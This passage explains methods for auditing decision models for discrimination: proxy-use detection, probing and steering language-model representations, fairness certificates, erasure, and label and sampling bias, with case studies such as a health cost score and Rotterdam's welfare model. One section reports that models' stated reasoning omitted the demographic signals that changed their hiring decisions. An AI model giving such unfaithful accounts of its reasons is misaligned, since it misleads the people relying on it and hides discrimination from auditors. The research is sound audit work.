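Their main example is the bank that lends by zip code. In the simplified version here, everyone in zip codes W1 and W2 is white, everyone in B1 and B2 is Black, and all four have the same number of applicants. In each zip code, half of the applicants have a high interest in getting a loan and half have a low interest.

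| Whom the bank approves | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Rates among applicants with high interest | Proxy use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 100% | 0% | 100% and 0% | Yes, race itself |
| W1 and W2 | 100% | 0% | 100% and 0% | Yes |
| W1 and B1 | 50% | 50% | 50% and 50% | No |
| W1 and W2 if interest is high, B1 and B2 if it is low | 50% | 50% | 100% and 0% | Yes |

In the third and fourth models, the parity gap is zero and zip code affects the decision. The only step in the third model that uses zip code checks whether it is W1 or B1, which is unrelated to race. The fourth model has a step that checks whether the zip code is W1 or W2, which is the same as checking whether the applicant is white. As in the earlier version of this bank, the approvals that close the gap go to people who are unlikely to want a loan. Datta and colleagues call this masked proxy use.

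Since real proxies are rarely perfect, Datta and colleagues also measure both conditions on a scale. For a step with result U and a protected attribute A, the strength of the association is

1 − [H(U | A) + H(A | U)] / H(U, A)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(U | A) is the uncertainty about U that remains once A is known. The association is 0 if U and A are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The influence of a step is the chance that a random applicant's decision changes when their value for that step is replaced with another random applicant's. In the masked model, the zip-code step has an association of 1 and an influence of 0.5.

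Even a strong link can get only a moderate score on the association scale. The lender in the earlier example, which approved 95% of one group and 5% of the other based solely on postcode, scores about 0.55.

### Why the definition depends on the program

Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of proxy use that treats a model purely as a function from inputs to outputs can have all of the following properties:

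- **Explicit use:** if race is an input and affects the output, the model uses race.
- **Preprocessing:** if a model uses race, it still does after someone replaces one of its inputs with a calculation that always gives the same value.
- **Dummy:** adding or removing an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- **Independence:** if the inputs are unrelated to race, the model does not use race.

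*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) contains a short proof that can be illustrated with an invented example about a bank and a broker. Interest in a loan is again unrelated to race. The broker reports each applicant's interest to the bank as high or low, but swaps the two for Black applicants. The bank knows each applicant's race, undoes the swap, and approves everyone whose real interest is high.

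1. For a given report, changing the applicant's race changes the decision. By explicit use, the bank uses race.
2. Give the bank the real level of interest as well, which it ignores. By the dummy property, it still uses race.
3. Have the bank reconstruct the broker's report from the real interest and race, instead of reading it. The value is always the same, so by preprocessing the bank still uses race.
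4. The bank now reverses the interest of Black applicants and then reverses it back. As a function, this is the same as approving on real interest alone, so the model ignores race. By the dummy property, removing race as an input changes nothing, and the bank still uses race.

But the bank now looks only at interest, which is unrelated to race. Independence therefore implies that the bank does not use race, so the four properties contradict each other.

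Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by defining proxy use in terms of the steps written in the program. A program that reverses the interest twice computes the same function as one that reads it directly, but it contains extra steps.

However, the verdict can depend on how someone writes the model. The harmless rule "approve W1 and B1" makes the same decisions as "if the zip code is W1 or W2, approve only W1; otherwise, approve only B1", but the second version begins with a perfect proxy for race, and that step influences the result. Rewriting can also hide a proxy. If the bank writes its masked rule as four separate lines, one per zip code, no step has an association with race above about 0.21. Datta and colleagues accept that a company could deliberately evade their method, and they assume that it cooperates.

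### What does reading the model add to an output test?

An output test would also catch the masked bank, because an auditor who compares applicants with high interest will see that the bank approves all of the white ones and none of the Black ones. With query access, she can learn the entire rule from just eight applications, one for each combination of zip code and interest. The theorem therefore concerns what counts as using race, and doesn't show that output tests miss discrimination. In the broker story, the first and last versions of the bank make the same decision for every real applicant, so an auditor who cares only about how people are treated could reasonably ignore the difference between them.

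Reading the model mainly helps an auditor decide which comparisons to make. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 20 ways to divide applicants by one feature but 1,140 ways to choose three, each of which creates eight subgroups. Testing them all would run into the earlier problems of false alarms and small subgroups. If the model is readable, she can see which features it combines with zip code and test those combinations. A developer can also see which step to repair, and a court can judge that specific step.

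Datta and colleagues tried this on a decision tree trained on census data, treating a predicted income above $50,000 as loan approval. They had removed gender from the data, but the tree's first split was on relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". Their repair method replaced a later split on education with a constant, which greatly reduced the influence of relationship status.

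A second, less convincing case concerns promotion exams for 118 firefighters in New Haven, the subject of the US Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The promotion rule as a whole had an association with race of 0.044, while its parts for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. An auditor could have found this by comparing promotion rates within each rank, although Datta and colleagues argue that nobody could have identified it without looking inside the model. The differences between the three associations are also small for so few people.

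### Limits of the search

The search covers decision trees, random forests, rule lists and linear models. In a linear model, any group of terms can count as a step, so the search can detect that postcode and school together track race even if neither tracks it closely alone. A model with 20 terms has over a million such groups. Each check is a statistical test that can give a false alarm, so Datta and colleagues confirm what they find on separate data or correct for the number of tests.

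They did not apply the method to deep networks because the resulting programs would be too large. The method can also miss a proxy made up of many steps that each have little influence. Information about race may well be spread out this way in a large network, in which case an auditor would have to look for it in the activations instead.

The weights can show how strongly a step tracks race and how much it affects decisions, but someone also has to choose the cut-off for each and decide which proxies are acceptable. In a model trained on Japanese credit data, the strongest example Datta and colleagues report is a question about whether the applicant was jobless, which had an association of 0.020 with gender. They suggest a lender might justify it as a business necessity. They also note that US law does not treat a voluntary attribute such as hairstyle as a proxy, even when it is highly correlated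 with race.

Finally, the auditor needs each person's race or sex alongside the model's inputs, but a lender may never have recorded it. She may then have to infer it, and any errors will affect her estimate of how closely a step in the model tracks the protected attribute.

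## Do a model's learned representations show whether it discriminates?

Each layer of a neural network turns an application into a list of numbers, h, called a representation. An auditor with access to the network can record h for every applicant and look for information about race in it. Her findings may support the claim that the model encodes race, meaning that someone could work out an applicant's race from h. They may instead support the claim that the model uses this information, meaning that its decisions would change if the encoded race changed.

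### Encoding race and using it

A probe tests the first claim. The auditor records h for people whose race she knows and trains a small model to predict it, for example

p = σ(w·h + b)

where p is the estimated probability that A = 1 and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. She then tries the probe on new people. If it does much better than guessing, h encodes race.

If a probe can predict race from a model's representations, that is weak evidence that the model discriminates. Suppose one layer of a credit model holds just two numbers, income and race, and the next layer multiplies race by zero. The probe would be right every time, although race has no effect on any decision. Many credit models probably encode race to some extent, because income and postcode together often predict it.

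A failed probe doesn't rule out discrimination either. Suppose h holds two numbers, each 1 or −1, which always match for group 0 and always differ for group 1. If the two possible pairs are equally common within each group, each number alone is unrelated to race, so training the probe above gives w = 0 and the probe does no better than guessing. But a later layer could still compare the two numbers, and the model could refuse everyone in group 1.

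To test the second claim, the auditor has to change the encoded race and rerun the rest of the model. The simplest way to find a direction that stands for race is to subtract one group's average representation from the other's. Call the result v, and let v̂ be the same direction with length 1. Then

erasing: h′ = h − (h·v̂) v̂

steering: h′ = h + λv

Erasing removes whatever h contains along that direction, and steering adds an amount that the auditor sets with λ. If the decisions change, the model uses something in that direction, but it may not be race. For example, if group 1 has lower incomes, v also contains income, and erasing it would change the decisions of a lender that ignores race. Researchers therefore try to take the direction from texts that differ in race or gender and little else.

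*LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for erasing concepts, states that a model uses a concept only if its outputs carry information about that concept. This is usually right, but an exception is the lender described earlier, which approves group 0 applicants from the north of a town and group 1 applicants from the south. Its decisions are unrelated to race overall, although race affects every one of them. The last layer before such a decision may show no trace of race, so an auditor should look at earlier layers too.

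### Auditing a language model by steering

Cyberey and colleagues turned steering into an audit with six steps. In their credit example, these are:

1. Describe the setting. A bank uses a language model to label applicants as good or bad credit risks.
2. State a requirement. Gender should make no difference to the label. (For some concepts the requirement is the opposite: better grades should improve a student's chance of admission.)
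3. Write the test cases. Cyberey and colleagues turned 1,000 applicant profiles from a German dataset into prose and gave everyone's gender as "unknown".
4. Find a steering vector v for gender. They used sentences by ChatGPT that reflect gender stereotypes, and gave more weight to sentences that the audited model itself associated strongly with one gender.
5. Steer the model as it reads each profile, and record its predictions for 11 values of λ between −1 (masculine) and 1 (feminine).
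6. Fit a straight line to the predictions. The slope is the sensitivity score, and the model passes if the score is close enough to zero.

In step 5, they first remove any gender signal that is already there:

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv, with ρ = (h − h₀)·v̂

Here h₀ is the average representation of neutral sentences, so ρ measures how far h already leans towards one gender. They found the vector for race in a similar way, from texts in African American and mainstream white dialects of English.

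They tried the method on four simulated tasks.

| Task | What the model reads | What it decides | Attribute | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | Something the defendant said, in one of the two dialects | Convict or acquit; life or death | Race | Saul-7B |
| Credit scoring | A profile with 20 facts about the applicant | Good or bad risk | Gender | Fin-Llama3 |
| College admission | Grades, activities, number of strong references, first name | Admit or not | Both | None |
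| Medical diagnosis | An exam question about a patient | One of four answers | Both | Med-Llama3 |

Three general models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B) did every task. All six models are small by the standards of late 2026.

For comparison, Cyberey and colleagues also ran an output test on each task, changing the stated gender, the name or the dialect. On admissions and medicine, both methods mostly found differences of less than 1 percentage point, so steering does not always find bias. On the other two tasks, the methods often disagreed. In credit scoring, Llama-3.1 showed a gender difference of under 1 point in the output test but about 5 points under steering, with men more likely to get the "bad" label. In the trials, Saul-7B convicted speakers of the African American dialect about 2.5 points more often in the output test, while steering gave a score of about 20.

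The two figures in each pair are on different scales. The output test compares women with men, whereas the steering score is the change for one unit of λ, which is half the full range from masculine to feminine. Moving Llama-3.1 across the whole range would change its predictions by roughly 10 points.

### Would a real applicant meet this bias?

A model could be very sensitive to an artificial change in its representation that no real application causes. If loan applications contain few clues to gender, for example, h may never move far along the gender direction. An auditor could check this by measuring ρ for real applications. If the average man and the average woman differ by 0.2 on the λ scale, a slope of 5 predicts a gap of about 1 point between them.

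Cyberey and colleagues used a different test, replacing the stated gender with first names. They used US birth records to find the share of girls among babies with each name. They expected that if steering had found a real weakness, strongly gendered names would reveal it. The table shows the difference in the predicted chance of a "bad" label, in percentage points. Negative figures mean that men fare worse.

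| Model | Gender stated | Steering | Steering, second vector | Most gendered names only | Next band of names added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.3 | −1.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −2.9 | −1.0 |
| Fin-Llama3 | +1.1 | −3.7 | −2.2 | −1.8 | −0.4 |

(Qwen2.5 showed differences of 1 to 2 points with every method.)

This is good evidence that the bias found by steering is real. For Llama-3.1, names produced a gap six times as large as the words "female" and "male" did. For Fin-Llama3, the gap with names ran in the direction that steering had indicated, while the gap with stated gender ran in the opposite direction. This bias could well affect an applicant called James or Mary.

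This evidence is limited because much of the gap depends on the most strongly gendered names. For Llama-3.1, the gap fell from 4.3 points to 1.3 when slightly less gendered names were included. Names also suggest age and class, which may affect the results. And because an output test confirmed the bias, an auditor who had thought of using strongly gendered names could have found the gap without access to the weights. Here, steering mainly showed that the first output test had missed something.

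Nothing comparable confirms the results on the trial task. Cyberey and colleagues ran a second output test that stated the speaker's race. They also made a second steering vector from texts that people wrote as themselves and as someone of another race. The figures are in points, and positive ones mean more convictions for Black defendants.

| Model | Output test, dialect | Output test, race stated | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, second vector |
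|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

Saul-7B scored 19.7 with the first vector and 4.6 with the second. Cyberey and colleagues think this is because the two vectors come from different layers and have different scales. An auditor who passed models scoring below 5 would have failed Saul-7B using the first vector and passed it using the second. The two output tests of Saul-7B did worse, since they gave different results for which group the model treats more harshly.

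Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering is the more consistent method. It is more consistent in these results, but the two vectors for a given model usually point in similar directions, so we would expect similar scores whether or not either vector measures discrimination. For the three general models, steering indicates bias against Black defendants, while both output tests lean the other way. If a court gave one of these models a transcript that stated the defendant's race, the output test would describe how the model treated the defendant, and the steering score would get the direction of the bias wrong. The methods may disagree because the models respond to an explicit mention of race with extra leniency. Another possible explanation is that the dialect vector partly represents informal speech, but this is less likely because the second vector gave similar results for these three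 models.

Steering could also disturb facts that ought to matter. To check, Cyberey and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the credit predictions came from each fact in the profile, such as credit history:

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

where y is the prediction and xᵢ is the fact. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, stating the gender by up to 0.02 and adding names by up to 0.07. So the gender vector left the role of the listed facts almost untouched. The check can't detect an unwanted concept that isn't among them.

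### A biased representation without a biased decision

A model can also represent people differently by group without treating them differently. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) looked for a direction that stands for a user's competence by subtracting the average representation of sentences like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from that of sentences by self-described experts. A prompt's competence score is how far its representation lies along this direction.

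They then gave three small open models 2,000 work-related questions from 20 occupations, and added a line in which the user mentioned their gender, race or income. The scores differed between groups, though not always in the direction of a familiar stereotype. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to white and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian ones, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users. The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender, but it did change with income. (Fuentes and Mueller also write, in the caption to their main results, that they saw no significant differences by gender or race. It is unclear whether this covers the competence scores.)

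The direction does affect decisions. In a hiring task with 111 CVs, steering Gemma-2-2B towards competence raised the share of candidates it would hire from 50% to 75%, and steering it the other way lowered the share to 25%. Yet hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups. For Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher competence scores than accepted ones, so the direction can't simply measure how highly the model rates a candidate.

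Fuentes and Mueller regard the differences in representation as latent bias, which an unusual prompt or further training might bring out. That is plausible, but they don't demonstrate it. An employer that hires from each group at the same rate satisfies demographic parity, even if an intermediate layer of the model represents the groups differently. An auditor could still reasonably use such a difference to decide which prompts to test next.

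### Removing the bias from inside

Better evidence that a model uses race comes from removing the encoded race and seeing the gap shrink. Karvonen and Marks did this for the hiring bias that appeared when they added realistic details to their prompts. They found directions for race and gender in each layer, using a separate set of artificial texts, and then replaced every activation h with

h′ = h − (h·u − b) u

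where u is the direction with length 1 and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. This gives everyone the same neutral value. Setting the value to zero instead, as in plain erasure, stopped some models from giving valid answers.

When the prompt included details about the company Meta, Mistral Small favoured Black candidates by 11 points, despite instructions not to discriminate. After the edit, the gaps in the four open models tested were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was their college, even though the directions came from texts that signalled race in other ways. This suggests that the models convert different clues into something like a common representation of race, and then use it.

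The edit had modest side effects. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and average acceptance rates in settings without bias moved by at most 1.8 points. Such edits may not always work this well. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier study by Nguyen and Tan, who roughly halved racial bias in two small models but found that the fix carried over poorly to differently worded prompts.

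The models' explanations did not reveal this bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of three commercial models for mentions of race or gender, had GPT-4o review it too, and found none. They also looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and the reasoning never mentioned the signal. An auditor who relied on the stated reasons would have cleared all of these models. An output test with realistic prompts was enough to expose the bias, but repairing it required access to the internals.

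### How readable are large networks?

Steering and erasure require the auditor to name a concept in advance. An auditor who could read the network, as she can read a decision tree, might find a proxy she hadn't thought of. A large network is much harder to read, partly because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts.

Vig and colleagues followed gender bias through particular neurons and attention heads (components that pass information between words) in language models, and Chandna and colleagues identified internal connections associated with biased behaviour. Cyberey and colleagues, who cite both studies, point out that such work mostly locates biased associations, which doesn't show that the model's decisions are unfair. Their own method shows that a concept affects decisions, but doesn't fully show which words in an application trigger it. It also assumes that the concept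 lies along a single direction, and Engels and colleagues have found features in language models that don't.

If an auditor could list the neurons that respond to names, dialects or colleges, she could switch them off and see which decisions change. Audits of language models would then be closer to the inspection that Datta and colleagues carried out on small models. They would still fall short of reading a rule list, because hundreds of neurons might together represent race, and the auditor would have to follow their combined effect through many layers. Even if she understood 90% of the neurons in a network with a million, a proxy could be among the other 100,000.

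### When a representation guarantees parity

An auditor who could prove that a representation contains no information about race would have a strong guarantee. If the representation h is statistically independent of race, A, then every possible value of h is equally common in both groups. Any classifier g that sees only h will therefore approve the same share of each group, whatever the developer's intentions. The guarantee no longer holds if the lender also gives the classifier other information, such as the applicant's postcode.

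A weaker version allows for some information about A. Treat the classifier's approvals as guesses that A = 1, and its refusals as guesses that A = 0. Its balanced accuracy, meaning the average of its accuracy in the two groups, is

BA(g) = ½ [P(g = 0 | A = 0) + P(g = 1 | A = 1)] = ½ [1 + P(g = 1 | A = 1) − P(g = 1 | A = 0)]

The difference between the two approval rates is therefore 2 BA(g) − 1. No classifier can guess A better than the best possible guesser g*, so every classifier built on h has a parity gap of at most

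2 BA(g*) − 1

If the best possible guesser has a balanced accuracy of 60%, no lender can produce a gap of more than 20 points from h. An ordinary probe doesn't provide this guarantee. A probe that scores 60% shows that a gap of 20 points is possible, but a better probe might score 80%, which would show that a gap of 60 points is possible.

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) solves this problem by allowing only a limited number of representations. A decision tree sorts people into a few cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same h. Suppose three cells contain 50%, 30% and 20% of group 0 and 40%, 30% and 30% of group 1. A classifier that approves only the first cell has a gap of 10 points, the largest possible. With real data the auditor has to estimate these shares, so the method puts confidence limits on each group's size, on the mix of groups in each cell and on the average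 over the cells. Together, these limits give an upper limit on the gap that holds with 95% confidence.

In one example using health data, with age as the protected attribute, a classifier had a measured gap of 26.2 points, and the certified limit was 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the limit. The limit can be much looser. On another prediction task, it was 73 points for a representation whose classifier had a gap of no more than 20.

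*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets the developer choose the limit and the confidence level in advance. The method creates a representation, trains an adversary to predict A from it, and measures the adversary's success on held-out data. If the result isn't clearly within the limit, the method returns no representation. In tests on three datasets, it kept the gap within the limit in at least 90% of runs, as intended. However, the proof assumes an optimal adversary, and in practice the adversary is a trained network that only approximates one. FARE avoids that assumption but produces a coarser representation.

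A representation can easily be independent of A if it doesn't have to be useful. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) points out that a random representation gets a perfect certificate. An existing credit model's representation is unlikely to get a good one, because income and payment history usually differ between groups. These certificates are therefore mainly useful to developers who design a representation to pass.

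### What linear erasure guarantees

For existing models, linear erasure is more practical but promises less. *LEACE* proves that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess at A, by the usual measures of error, exactly when the two groups have the same average representation. It also gives the smallest change that achieves this:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. μ is the overall average, and P picks out the part of the rescaled data that is correlated with A.

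Every linear score then has the same average in both groups, but the approval rates can still differ. In the earlier lending table, 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 would repay. Suppose a score is 1 for people who would repay and 0 for everyone else. The group averages are 0.8 and 0.4. Erasure has to make them equal, and one way to do this is to add 0.4 to the score of everyone in group 1:

| | Would repay | Would default | Average |
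|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Group 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A lender that approves scores above 1.2 now approves 40% of group 1 and nobody in group 0. Race is also easy to infer among people who would repay, since those in group 1 all have higher scores.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this second problem is unavoidable when the outcome is associated with the protected attribute. In that case, linear erasure over the whole population must either destroy the linear information about the outcome or leave the attribute linearly readable among people with the same outcome. The attribute remained readable in this way in all four image models they tested. They also warned that a linear probe trained on the data used for the erasure will score exactly 50% because of how the method works, so that result gives an auditor no evidence about new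 people.

Nonlinear models may recover more. In the example of the two matching numbers, the group averages are already equal, so erasure changes nothing. Even models close to linear can sometimes recover an erased concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, showed that under certain assumptions a simple yes-or-no classifier can't do this, but a classifier with several possible outputs sometimes can. A lender that sorts applicants into "approve", "refer" and "refuse" is using a classifier with several outputs.

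### New populations and other fairness criteria

A parity certificate, like a statistical bound on a measured gap, covers only the population that supplied the data. Suppose a representation consists of an applicant's income band, and both groups in one town have the same income distribution. Every classifier that uses only the income band has parity in that town. But in a town where one group earns more, a classifier that approves high earners lacks parity.

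Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved that a representation can guarantee parity for every population only if it treats everyone alike, which makes it useless. Any classifier that approves some people and refuses others must approve some people in one group and refuse some in the other. If the next applicants all come from those two sets, the gap in approval rates is 100 percentage points. This is a worst case, and a small change in the applicants would have a smaller effect.

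Equalized odds is harder to guarantee, even if the population never changes. Suppose a representation allows perfect prediction of who would repay a car loan and who would repay a mortgage. A lender could then use the mortgage prediction to decide on car loans, or the reverse. If the representation guarantees equalized odds, both policies must satisfy it. Lechner and colleagues proved that, for two different tasks, both policies can't do so unless the groups have equal success rates in each task. *Fair Representation* (2021) reaches a compatible result for seven group criteria. It shows that a representation can guarantee them all exactly only when the known conflicts between such criteria disappear. Otherwise, it can guarantee them approximately.

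A representation can guarantee equalized odds for a single known task. The simplest such representation contains only the true outcome, so nobody using it can distinguish between two people who would both repay a loan. But its designer would need outcome data, which a lender doesn't have for applicants it refused.

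## What does access to the training data add?

Equalized odds compares a model's decisions with the true outcome, Y, but a developer usually has only a recorded label, such as "missed three payments within two years" for a lender. An auditor needs the training data and its documentation to find out what the label measures, whom the records leave out and how earlier decisions shaped them. Explanations and weights show only how the model turns inputs into predictions.

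Label bias is error in the label that disadvantages one group more than another. Sampling bias occurs when the people in the data differ systematically from the people the model will assess. A lender that learns about repayment only from applicants it approved has sampling bias. If its staff are also quicker to record a missed payment for group 1, it has label bias too.

### A health score that predicted costs

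In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The hospital they worked with automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers had the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, the insurance claims used as inputs, later costs, and medical records with diagnoses and test results. They also knew the label, which was a patient's total medical costs in the following year. They did not have the maker's national training set, and their analysis did not require the model's weights. The model did not receive race as an input.

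| At the same risk score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illnesses, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Costs the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Costs the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost, on average, $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in cost, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

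To estimate how much this mattered, they simulated a selection without the disparity. They compared a white patient just above the 97th percentile with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the white patient had fewer chronic illnesses. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure measures the disparity, but a better model would probably not achieve it, because the swaps rely on illnesses from the year that the score was supposed to predict, and that information isn't available in advance. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, with different labels and without race, the change was smaller. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

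| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label still nearly doubled the Black share. The maker then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

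### Would other audits have caught it?

A hypothetical model ranks patients only by last year's costs. Care costs $2,000 per illness in group 0 and $1,600 in group 1, so a group 0 patient with four illnesses and a group 1 patient with five both have costs of $8,000 and get the same rank. "You ranked high because your care cost $8,000" is a completely faithful explanation. The model has one input and no hidden steps, and it meets the narrow version of individual fairness because it never receives race.

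The commercial model had many more inputs, but an auditor would have faced the same difficulty. A faithful explanation could have listed a patient's diagnoses and hospital stays, and a complete reading of the weights would have shown that the model predicted costs competently. A search for proxy use might have flagged individual steps in the model's computation but could not have shown that the target was wrong.

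A comparison of selection rates would have wrongly suggested that the model favoured Black patients, since the 17.7% figure implies that it put forward roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. A calibration test with cost as the outcome would have found little difference between the groups. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing" and argue that auditors should ask who chose the target and what the alternatives were. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes that comparing performance across groups doesn't test whether a model predicts what its users intend it to predict, and proposes a separate check.

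The choice of cost was publicly known. An actuarial society had judged the ten most widely used models of this kind, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias by comparing outputs with outcomes because they had a second measure of health. An auditor who receives only a lender's inputs and labels may not have a second measure.

### Can the data reveal their own errors?

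*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to look for label bias without outside information. The auditor trains a classifier on the data and measures how well it separates favourable from unfavourable labels in each group. If many of one group's labels are wrong, the classifier should predict that group's labels less accurately.

This works best when the errors look like noise. The classifier can learn a consistent error, such as a lower cost for every patient in a group, so the labels would look clean. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), which uses a related method on medical and other images, acknowledges the same weakness and recommends treating the results as signs of possible bias, not as estimates of the true error.

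Missing people are easier to find, because the auditor can compare the data with a census or a list of applicants. They may also matter less. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately damaged the training data for several models, either by removing people from the disadvantaged group or by changing some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They then measured the gap in true positive rates on data they had left alone. These are some of their results, in percentage points:

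| Data and disadvantaged group | No change | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| NIH chest images, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| COMPAS data, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Folktables employment, non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

In most of the datasets, wrong labels did much more damage than people missing from the data. Ceccon and colleagues suggest that when 20% of a group's favourable labels are wrong, leaving the group out may be better for its members. Their evidence is weak, because in most datasets the improvement was smaller than the variation between training runs. The test data also kept their original labels, which may themselves be biased. In the COMPAS data, for example, an arrest stands in for a crime.

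### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Outsiders rarely obtain both a model and its data. The news organisations Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained both for a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' impressions. Officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year.

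In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain how they got access. After freedom of information requests and long negotiations, the city released its source code and eventually the model file. It refused to release the training data, but accidentally included them in the code of a web page of charts. These data lacked the labels, which recorded whether investigators had found fraud.

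| Evidence | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Source code | The city had written a test for whether the model flagged too many people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status. It confirmed that it had not used the test. |
| Model file, run on the training records | Giving everyone poor Dutch instead of good Dutch made people 2.2 times as likely to be flagged. Changing everyone from a man to a woman raised the average score by almost 0.02. |
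| Training data and population statistics | The data included 52 people under 27. A representative sample would have included about 880. |
| Internal documents | Investigators had found fraud or another breach for about half of the people in the training data, but for only 21% of a random sample of recipients. |

The model and the data were most informative together. From the model alone, an auditor could learn that age was the most important input and that younger people got higher scores, but not whether that rule came from 52 young people or 880. With the data, she could also see that the city had very little evidence for treating young people as a risk.

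The gap between 50% and 21% is a sign of sampling bias. The city drew its training data from random checks, people flagged by earlier versions of the model, anonymous tips, and investigations of particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Suppose that 20% of men and 20% of women break the rules, but the city investigates men at random and women only after a tip, and 60% of tips are correct. The records will then show that 20% of the men investigated and 60% of the women broke the rules, and a model trained on them will give women higher scores. Every label is correct, so an auditor can't find the bias by checking individual cases and has to know why the city investigated each person.

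Without the labels, Braun and colleagues could not compare error rates or check whether a given score meant the same risk for men and women. Labels from the random checks would have been the most useful, but the researchers didn't know which records came from those checks. Rotterdam has not used the model since the beginning of 2022, according to *reexamining benefit recipients*, the municipality's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms.

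### Why data can't replace the model

The range of models that fit the COMPAS scores showed that developers can build very different models from the same data, so an auditor with only the data can't tell which one a company has built. Ceccon and colleagues also found that the same kind of label error can have very different effects. Changing all of a group's favourable labels raised the gap by 47 points for the chest images and by 4 points for employment. They attribute the difference mainly to proxies. If the other features reveal who belongs to a group, the model can learn to apply the wrong labels to that group alone.

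An audit of ClinicalBERT, a language model that fills in missing words in medical text, appears to offer more striking evidence. In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) trained the model on about 2 million notes from one hospital's intensive care units. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) used 98 sentences from these notes, such as one about a patient who "became [blank]" when staff tried to move them. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" and measured how the probabilities of words like "agitated" or "refused" differed from those with "white male".

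Soetan then counted how often each word appeared in the notes of patients of each race. If the model gave a word a lower probability for Black patients but the word was more common in their notes, the finding contradicted the data. Of 32 statistically significant findings, 21 (65.6%) contradicted the data. Soetan concludes that the bias comes mainly from the model, not from its training data.

The numbers don't support such a firm conclusion. If each finding had a 50% chance of contradicting the data, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 11% of the time. The findings also aren't independent, since those for Black men and Black women rely on the same word counts. The paper lists only 17 of the 32 findings. It reports that all 17 remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, but two have a p-value of 0.050. Under the procedure the paper names, those two could remain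 significant only if almost every test had been significant, and most combinations of word and group are not on the list.

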